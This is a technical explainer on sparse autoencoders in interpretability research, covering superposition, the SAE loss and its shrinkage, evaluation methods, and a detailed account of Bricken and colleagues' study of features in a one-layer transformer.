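# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features, and their limits on weights and other parameter-space objects

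## How a sparse autoencoder separates features in activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and many of those directions have a meaning that a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by examining its parts. Its training objective comes from 1990s models of the visual cortex. Its use on language models spread after 2023 and continues. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, lists SAEs for open models as recent as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

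An SAE takes as input a network's activations, the numbers the network produces while it runs. Researchers have also tried the idea on other objects, including the vectors they add to a model to steer it, the changes that fine-tuning makes, the weights themselves and the gradients of training. An SAE trained on activations may misread other kinds of vectors, and a sparse dictionary trained on weights or gradients may find little. Even a correct dictionary of activations may not show which weights do the computing. Telling these failures apart requires understanding what the method does with activations and what it assumes about its data.

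### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple steps. Most steps multiply a vector by a matrix and add another vector. Nonlinear functions are applied between these steps. The simplest common one, the ReLU, replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

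The vectors in between, called activations, change with every input. Here, an activation is the whole vector that a network produces at one layer for one position of the input. In a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate, each coordinate is called a neuron. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call the space of all activation vectors activation space, which is $\mathbb{R}^d$ for $d$ neurons.

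Language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on the 2021 paper that set out this view, writes one block of the model as

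$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1}).$$

Each $h$ is an attention head, which carries information from one token's position to another's. The $m$ is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It maps the vector into a usually wider layer of neurons, applies the nonlinear function and maps the result back. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream and on the neurons inside the MLP.

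### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading a network one neuron at a time only sometimes works, because a neuron is usually polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Brains seem to have polysemantic neurons too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

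Researchers want to read features from a network's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". If features are directions, then an activation with several features present is a weighted sum of their directions, and the weights measure how strongly each feature is present.

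Those directions need not line up with the neurons, and in the residual stream there is no reason to expect them to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying an invertible linear map to a residual stream vector, then undoing it in the weights that follow, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but completely changes the coordinates. In an MLP, the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special and gives some reason to expect features to align with them, but they often don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this geometrically: training determines the feature directions while the architecture sets the axes, and a single axis can overlap with several meaningful directions.

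### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues developed an explanation for the mismatch, the superposition hypothesis, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Although a space of several hundred dimensions has room for only that many directions at right angles to each other, it has room for a very large number that are almost at right angles.

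When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction also looks slightly active, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

Elhage and colleagues built a model with known features to test whether training finds this arrangement. They drew a vector $x$ of synthetic features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The model compressed $x$ to fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and approximated it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the model kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest when the features were dense. When they were sparse, it stored more than two, with some overlap. A version without the ReLU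 did not store more than two at any sparsity.

A small case makes the role of the ReLU plain. Take three directions in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each of the three directions has length 1, and any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only feature 1 is active, with strength $a$, the activation is $a\,d_1$, and its inner products with the three directions are $a$, $-a/2$ and $-a/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact even though three features share two dimensions. Without the ReLU, the two wrong values would remain. For three equally important and equally sparse features, Elhage and colleagues give this equilateral triangle as the optimal layout. The first coordinates of the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$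 and $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate of an activation mixes all three features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three vectors, standing for red, green and blue, to show what happens when sparsity fails. The vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three colours changes nothing in the plane. A dark red with coefficients $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with coefficients $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ land on the same point, and white lands on the origin, where black is. If at most two colours may be present and no coefficient is negative, then one coefficient has to be zero. This rules out shifting all three, so each point in the plane has exactly one set of coefficients. Every method in this family relies on the assumption of sparsity because it can determine the features when the activation alone doesn't.

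Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) lists another possibility from work by Lecomte and colleagues, that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when good performance does not require them.

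Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. This weakens the argument that interpreting activations requires a basis other than neurons. The finding doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no neurons.

Storing features in superposition takes few resources, but computing with them takes many, which will matter when we turn to weights. *Spectral Superposition* reports bounds by Adler and Shavit showing that, for a broad class of tasks, computing $m'$ outputs in superposition requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters. A network can have far fewer neurons than outputs, but not far fewer parameters than outputs.

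### The equations

In the toy model the researchers planted the features and knew $W$. In a real network they have only the activations, and both the directions and the strengths are unknown. An SAE learns the two together. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it computes $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually larger than $d$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

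Each of the $m$ hidden units, called a latent, has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The encoder takes the inner product of the centred activation with each latent's encoder direction and adds the latent's entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$, which is usually negative and so acts as a threshold. The ReLU outputs zero for any latent whose inner product is below its threshold. The decoder then sums the decoder directions of the active latents, each weighted by its latent's value in $f$. The full set of decoder directions is called the dictionary. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ represents what is common to all activations. The SAE subtracts it before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the latents only have to represent departures from it.

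Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make this loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction. Alone it would be useless, because with more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild $x$ perfectly, nearly all of them meaningless. The second term is the L1 norm of $f$, which for non-negative numbers is just their sum. It charges the SAE for every unit of latent activity, so that a latent stays off unless it pays for itself in accuracy. The constant $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange. (Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over coordinates where others sum it, so values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable.)

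Bricken and colleagues hold each decoder column at length 1 throughout training. Otherwise, training could reduce the sparsity penalty without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this shrinks the penalty towards zero.

Because the dictionary columns have unit length, the latent values needed to rebuild a centred vector exactly must sum to at least the vector's length. They reach that minimum only when every active direction points the same way as the vector. For example, an activation of length 1 along $d_2$ has an L1 penalty of 1 if the dictionary contains $d_2$. If the dictionary contains only the two axes and their negatives, the penalty is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \approx 1.37$. So when many activations lie along a few rays, minimizing the loss moves dictionary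 directions toward those rays, which is why training with an L1 penalty can find feature directions.

The sparsity penalty can also favor combining features that often occur together, because a single latent along their sum incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. Here, $d_1 + d_2$ has length 1, so a spare latent in that direction would reproduce the combination with a penalty of 1, compared with 2 for the two true features. Descriptions of the data with a low penalty may or may not match the units that the network uses, so a latent is only a candidate feature until there is further evidence.

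### The debt to sparse coding

Neuroscientists wrote down nearly the same objective decades earlier. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* traces it to Horace Barlow's hypothesis that sensory neurons represent the world accurately while keeping as few neurons active as possible. Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the hypothesis into an algorithm that learns from patches of natural images. The algorithm developed units that respond to an oriented edge at one place in the image, much like cells in the primary visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then took up the overcomplete case, in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, the same problem that superposition poses.

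*Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* gives the standard sparse coding objective as squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute coefficients, with each basis vector at length 1. An SAE differs from classical sparse coding in how it computes the coefficients. Classical sparse coding alternates between solving an optimisation problem for every image, with the dictionary fixed, and improving the dictionary. An SAE computes the coefficients in a single pass through the encoder.

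A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a relatively weak method for recovering a sparse code, and Bricken and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. Exact recovery is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and a transformer layer does not solve it either. A stronger algorithm could therefore find features that the model cannot use. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the model. The researchers also chose the SAE because it scales easily to billions of samples.

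### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle shows the drawback of using a single pass. Suppose the dictionary and the encoder both use exactly the true directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, both biases are zero, and $\lambda = 0.2$.

For $x = 2d_1 = (2, 0)$, the inner products are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. Only the first latent fires, with value 2, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the loss is not at its minimum. With only the first latent in use, the loss as a function of its value $f_1$ is

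$$(2 - f_1)^2 + 0.2 f_1,$$

and its derivative, $-2(2 - f_1) + 0.2$, vanishes at $f_1 = 1.9$. The true value of 2 costs 0.40 in penalty alone. At 1.9 the penalty is 0.38 and the squared error 0.01, for a total of 0.39. Switching on either of the other latents only makes this worse. Training will therefore prefer 1.9, and the encoder can produce it with a bias of $-0.1$.

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines as the systematic underestimation of feature activations. For one active feature of true strength $g$, the best code is $g - \lambda/2$. The reduction is constant, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 2 loses 5 per cent, one of strength 0.2 loses half, and one of strength 0.1 or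 less never appears. The post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives a reduction of $cd/2$, where $c$ is the L1 coefficient, because it averages the squared error over $d$ dimensions. Later designs address shrinkage in different ways. Gated SAEs separate the choice of latents from the estimate of their size, while TopK SAEs drop the L1 term and keep only the $K$ largest latents.

Now let two features be active: $x = d_1 + d_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true code is 1 and 1. The encoder, still with zero bias, computes

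$$d_1 \cdot x = 1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12, \qquad d_2 \cdot x = -\tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac12, \qquad d_3 \cdot x = -1.$$

The two correct latents fire and the third stays off, but each of the two loses half its value to interference from the other, so the reconstruction is $\tfrac12 x$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the code that minimises the loss is 0.8 and 0.8, so shrinkage from the penalty accounts for 0.2 of the missing 0.5 and the encoder for 0.3.

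Bricken and colleagues let the encoder differ from the decoder and found that it learned to tilt the encoder directions of similar latents apart, which reduces confusion between them. No tilt is enough to fix the error in the triangle. To output 1 for feature 1, whether it appears alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, the first encoder direction would have to be orthogonal to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and in a plane only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. Doubling the encoder's gain corrects the output for pairs but makes it 2 for every feature that appears alone.

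An iterative method can avoid this problem, but a single pass through a linear map and a ReLU cannot. The iterative method encodes $x$, subtracts the reconstruction, encodes the remainder and adds the result to the earlier code. As it repeats these steps, the codes go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approach 1.

Feature directions in real layers can overlap less than three vectors in a plane. Under a standard bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote, the largest overlap among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$. This minimum is exactly $\tfrac12$ for three vectors in a plane and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. At an overlap of 0.04, one other active feature causes little interference, but the combined interference from many active features can still matter.

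One encoder pass can generally find the right latents but gets their magnitudes wrong. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that one linear map, a suitable bias and a ReLU can recover exactly which features are active, given the true dictionary. For well-spread dictionaries, this works with high probability when the active set is random and its expected size is at most on the order of $d / \log n$. If it has to work for every possible active set, the limit falls to the order of $\sqrt{d}$. These results don't show whether training finds the true dictionary.

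### How researchers judge an SAE

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Bricken and colleagues tried to guide their work with a single metric based on total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Researchers instead use several partial measures.

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input position. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0 but raises the error, so neither measure is very informative alone. For example, an SAE with a tiny error but hundreds of active latents per token does little to make the activations interpretable.

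Dead latents never fire on a large sample of data, so they make a dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 168 of 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples, even though training had periodically reset inactive latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can make the model much worse even when the squared error is small, because the model may rely on exactly the part that the SAE leaves out. So researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse it predicts text. They can report the increase in loss as a share of the increase caused by deleting the layer's output. In Bricken and colleagues' test, substituting the reconstruction caused 21 per cent of the increase that deleting the MLP's activations did, which means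 the SAE recovered 79 per cent. They regard such percentages as overestimates, because a model with a layer deleted is a very weak baseline. The raw change often looks worse. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* cites a case from Cunningham and colleagues in which perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 25 to 40 when a reconstruction replaced the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70m, a small open model.

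None of these measures shows what a latent means. To find out, researchers look at the texts on which it fires, and because there are too many latents to check by hand, they use language models for most of this work. In the common procedure, one model reads examples on which the latent fires strongly and weakly and writes a short explanation. A second model receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts where the latent will fire. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler variant in which the second model only marks whether the concept is present in each text.

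A high interpretability score means that someone can describe when the latent fires, but not that the network learned anything interesting. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their model and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. The median automated score on activations went up. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on only one token, which made them easy to explain. Human raters, who also considered each latent's effect on the model's output, still scored the trained model higher. The test on activations alone therefore partly measures how simple a latent is. To show that the network uses a latent, one has to change it and measure the effect downstream.

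### What the method needs from its data

An SAE returns a code for any vector of the right length, but whether the code means anything depends on how well the data fit the many assumptions built into the loss.

Each sample should be close to a sum of a few directions with non-negative weights, plus a component common to all samples. The directions should come from one shared set and be reused in different combinations across samples. There is some reason to expect this in a transformer, because its layers communicate by adding vectors to a common stream and each input involves only a few of the many concepts the model can represent. This is still an empirical claim about activations, and it is not evidence that other kinds of vector have the same structure.

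The loss forces latents to capture something shared across samples only when there are many more samples than latents. A dictionary with one column can perfectly reconstruct a single vector using one latent, without finding any shared structure. Similarly, with a thousand vectors and a thousand latents, each vector can have its own column. This gives zero error, an L0 of 1, and the smallest L1 penalty possible for a perfect reconstruction. Such an SAE does very well on every numerical measure above except the interpretability score, even though it only copies the data. Classical sparse coding has the same requirement. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* describes the learning problem as presupposing a sufficient number of observed images.

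Training data for language models is practically unlimited, because every token of text yields another activation vector. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each, shuffled them, and trained on 8 billion activation vectors. That is about two million vectors per latent for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and about 61,000 per latent for their largest dictionary, which had 131,072. Rare features need that scale. A property present in one token out of a million still appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion. They also found that more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

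Parameter space has one dimension for each weight of a network, so the whole network is one point in it. A parameter-space object is anything in that space, such as a weight matrix, a fine-tuning update, a gradient or a component of the weights. A trained network has only one set of weights but can produce billions of activations.

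## Bricken et al.: features in a one-layer transformer

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. This model has one attention block and one MLP, and it predicts text poorly, but they called it, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Anthropic researchers had earlier worked out how a one-layer model with only attention makes its predictions, but their approach fails once the model has an MLP.

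Bricken et al.'s main claim is that SAE latents, which they call features, are much more monosemantic than neurons. A monosemantic unit responds to one recognisable thing.

### The model and its dictionaries

The MLP has 512 neurons and writes to a 128-dimensional residual stream. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. That is far more than such a small model needs, but they suspected that long training would give cleaner representations. They also trained a second model, B, on the same data with a different random seed.

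A latent's effects are easy to compute in a one-layer model because only linear maps and a rescaling step called layer normalisation lie between the MLP and the output. Each latent therefore raises or lowers the score of every possible next token by an amount nearly proportional to its own activation.

The team trained dictionaries on model A ranging from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). The run they analysed most, A/1, used 4,096 latents and trained for a million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors per step.

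Some latents stop firing during training. A latent that never fires receives no gradient, so it cannot recover by itself. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, the team looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million vectors) and resampled them. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which favoured activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. They scaled the chosen activation to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction. The new encoder vector pointed the same way but had a fifth of the average length among live latents, and its bias was set to zero. A resampled latent therefore fires weakly at first, on inputs like the one it came from, and barely affects the rest of the dictionary. The loss still jumped after resampling,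 and resampling too often made training diverge.

Besides the 168 dead latents, the finished dictionary had 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team could interpret almost none of these rare latents and considered them an artefact of SAE training. They excluded both groups, so their results for typical latents describe the remaining 3,636.

Bricken and colleagues also published a replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, who trained an SAE on an open one-layer model. Many of his latents were interpretable too, but more than half belonged to the group that fires very rarely. Nearly all of those had the same encoder direction, and 95 per cent of them fired on one input. He could not work out what the direction meant.

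### One latent for Arabic script

For close study, the team picked latents whose meaning a simple program can check. Latent 3450 of run A/1 fires on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks, so a program can recognise them without using the model. For a string $s$, the team estimated

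$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Each token's score is the highest value among the strings that end with it.

The first test measured specificity, the share of the latent's firing that falls on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. These figures may be slightly too low, because the test counts punctuation inside Arabic sentences as non-Arabic. Weak activations affect the model's predictions less, but a slight error in the latent's direction would show up in them.

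Sensitivity, meaning how reliably the latent fires on Arabic script, was lower. In a random sample, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. Latent 3450 typically fires only on the second, while another latent fires on the first. The dictionary therefore represents Arabic script with several latents. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between latent 3450 and the program's score was 0.74, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

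The SAE never sees the model's predictions during training, which makes them an independent check on the latent. To find the latent's effect on the scores of possible next tokens, called logits, the team multiplied its decoder direction $d$, written as a row, by the weights that follow:

$$v = d\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi L\, W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ maps the neurons to the residual stream, $\pi L$ approximates layer normalisation, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ maps the residual stream to one logit per token. Most entries of $v$ are near zero. A small, separate group of entries has large positive values, and these correspond to Arabic characters and tokens that help form them.

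The team also removed the latent while the model ran, because large logit weights would mean little if the latent fired only where other parts of the model had already made those tokens very unlikely. At every position, they subtracted the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the MLP activation and left everything else unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, especially where the latent had been more active. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts share.

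Bricken and colleagues then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and forced latent 3450 to the highest value they had observed. They report that this makes the model produce Arabic text, which shows that the direction can change the output by itself. But a list of numbers would never normally activate the latent that strongly, so the removal test is better evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

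Finally, the team compared the latent with individual neurons, since the SAE might simply have found one that responds to Arabic script. They searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The latent's decoder direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest by that measure are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Languages are a natural group to store in the same neuron because they rarely appear together. Someone who examined the model one neuron at a time would almost certainly have missed its representation of Arabic script.

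### DNA and base64

The team ran similar tests on a latent for DNA sequences and another for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The DNA latent had a correlation of 0.8 with a program that detects runs of the letters A, C, G and T. The researchers read a sample of cases where the latent and the program disagreed, and the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The program had missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation.

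The correlation was only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues mostly attribute this to the program, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, even though those have their own latent. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for this latent rests more on researchers reading examples than on an automatic check. They also acknowledge choosing these latents because they were easy to analyse. They could not easily have written a program for a latent that fires on text about fantasy games.

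### Ratings of typical latents and neurons

To find out how interpretable the other latents were, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the examples that activate them most strongly, so he looked at examples from 11 evenly spaced bands of activation and rated each band separately. The score was out of 14 and combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the logit weights.

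One person rated 412 activation bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The gap is very large, but the only rater worked on the project. Latents also scored worse in their lower activation bands, so some of them may still be polysemantic when they fire weakly.

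The automated test could cover many more latents. Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron from 49 examples, then used that explanation to predict activations on 540 tokens from 60 other examples. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

The size of that advantage depends on the choice of examples. The team included many passages on which the latent fires, because random text would contain very few. When they reweighted the results to match how often those passages occur naturally, many latents scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. On the random examples, an average of 88 per cent of a latent's activations were zero, compared with 54 per cent of a neuron's. When so few activations are nonzero, even a small rate of false alarms greatly lowers an explanation's score.

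In another test, based on logits, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a latent made a given token more likely. This was true of half the tokens, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Claude averaged 74 per cent for latents and 58 per cent for neurons. It did no better than guessing for the model with shuffled weights, whose latents had beaten the real ones on the activation test. This is unsurprising, because shuffling breaks any useful connection between activations and predictions, but it makes the logit test better evidence than the activation test that a latent has something to do with the model's own computation.

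These tests rate latents separately and don't measure how much of the MLP they explain together. The team measured that by the share of the MLP's contribution to the loss that the reconstruction recovers. It was 79 per cent for A/1 and 94.5 per cent for the largest dictionary, which has 32 times as many latents. Some latents have no clear meaning, so neither number is the share of the layer that people understand. In informal experiments, the team reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. They considered a stricter test that would replace the activations with ones predicted from the written explanations. They estimated that this would cost \$12,500 to \$25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

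The MLP maps 512 neurons to 128 residual stream dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. The SAE's squared-error loss penalizes mistakes in those dimensions as much as mistakes anywhere else, so some of the dictionary may describe variation that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Feature splitting

As the dictionary grows, several more specific latents often replace one general latent. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. In their dictionary with 512 latents, one seems to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three for base64, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

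Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both make nearly the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. The tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The third latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. It puzzled the team until they noticed how strongly it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

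Latents for "the" in technical prose also split as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. Latents from a smaller dictionary can also merge in a larger one, so these families don't form a simple tree.

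Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE of unlimited size would find. Many of these features would lie in tight clusters because they have similar effects on the output, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broader latent. This would explain some odd latents in the small dictionaries, such as one that fires on every word whose first token is "P". The model would have many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary can't separate. If this is right, there is a true number of features, but researchers don't need to know it to get a useful summary from a smaller dictionary. Anthropic's summary of the study describes dictionary size as a "knob" that sets the resolution.

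The sparsity penalty can also cause splitting when the model has no separate feature for each combination, because the penalty is lower when one latent, rather than two, represents features that occur together, such as "the" and physics. With 100 words and 100 subjects, a latent for every combination takes 10,000 latents, while a latent for each word and each subject takes 200. A larger dictionary has room for more of the combinations and so can reduce its penalty, even though the model represents only words and subjects.

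Bricken and colleagues discuss this possibility and agree that their penalty may push too far towards sparsity, but they think the model does represent some combinations separately. If it had only a "the" feature and a physics feature, its logits would have to be the sum of their two effects, and a separate feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. The more specific logit weights of split latents fit either explanation, because a latent that merely adds two directions would also add their logit weights, and tokens that both directions promote would rank highest.

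Bricken et al. also suggest that some features may not be single directions. If a model represents a property as a continuous surface, an SAE can keep adding latents to cover it without reaching a final list, so there would be no correct number of features.

Later work gives reasons for caution about counting latents. In a toy experiment, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of many sizes on networks that solve three small parity problems, a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising at every size tested, and at 10 the features disappeared. A count that levels off is therefore some evidence of a real limit, but whether it does so depends partly on the penalty. For language models, *Learning Multi-Level Features with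 Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger one's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives feature splitting from the training objective. It finds that dictionary learning recovers features stably when switching one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. Broad and narrow concepts break this condition, since text can't contain a comma without containing punctuation. Splitting should therefore be expected wherever concepts form a hierarchy, however the model stores them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats the dictionary's width as the researcher's choice, separate from the unknown number of features.

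### Universality across two models

To check whether the latents were accidents of one training run, Bricken et al. compared them with latents from a separately trained model. For each latent in A/1, they found the latent from model B whose activations correlated with it best over about 41 million tokens. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic latent and 0.92 for the DNA latent. The median across all the latents they analysed was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

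Latents with similar activations can still have different logit weights. For the two Arabic latents, the correlation between logit weights was only 0.23. Both promote Arabic tokens, but they also have small, mostly unrelated weights on the rest of the vocabulary, which the team attributes to interference. In a more extreme case, two latents fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated, even though both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next. When the team counted only the effect on the token that followed, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects.

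Some latents also resemble neurons or features from other studies. Anthropic had earlier found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text in models with a different activation function, and other researchers had found features for French and German. But the team found nothing that clearly matched the emotion neurons reported in models trained on both images and text.

Bricken and colleagues take these matches as a sign that features have "some existence beyond individual models". They remain agnostic about whether a model is really made of features or features are only a convenient description. The caution is reasonable, because both models learned from the same text and the two SAEs had the same penalty. A latent that fires on one particular token would have a close match in almost any model that processes that token. Combined latents, such as "the" in physics, could also appear in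 both dictionaries because they lower the penalty in both. Universality is good evidence that latents aren't pure accidents, although later tests found that even SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn many latents that don't match. Universality also doesn't show which level of splitting is right.

### What a one-layer model leaves out

In a model with one MLP, latents can affect one another only through the generated text, when one latent makes a token more likely and that token activates another latent at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compare these interactions to a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The base64 latent, for example, promotes tokens that activate it again. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, a latent that fires on capitals alternates with one that fires on underscores. In a larger dictionary, a chain of latents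 reproduces part of a standard phrase from software licences, which the model had apparently memorised. These systems describe how the model generates text over several steps, but they provide little evidence about how, within a single step, features in one layer of a deeper model help compute features in the next.

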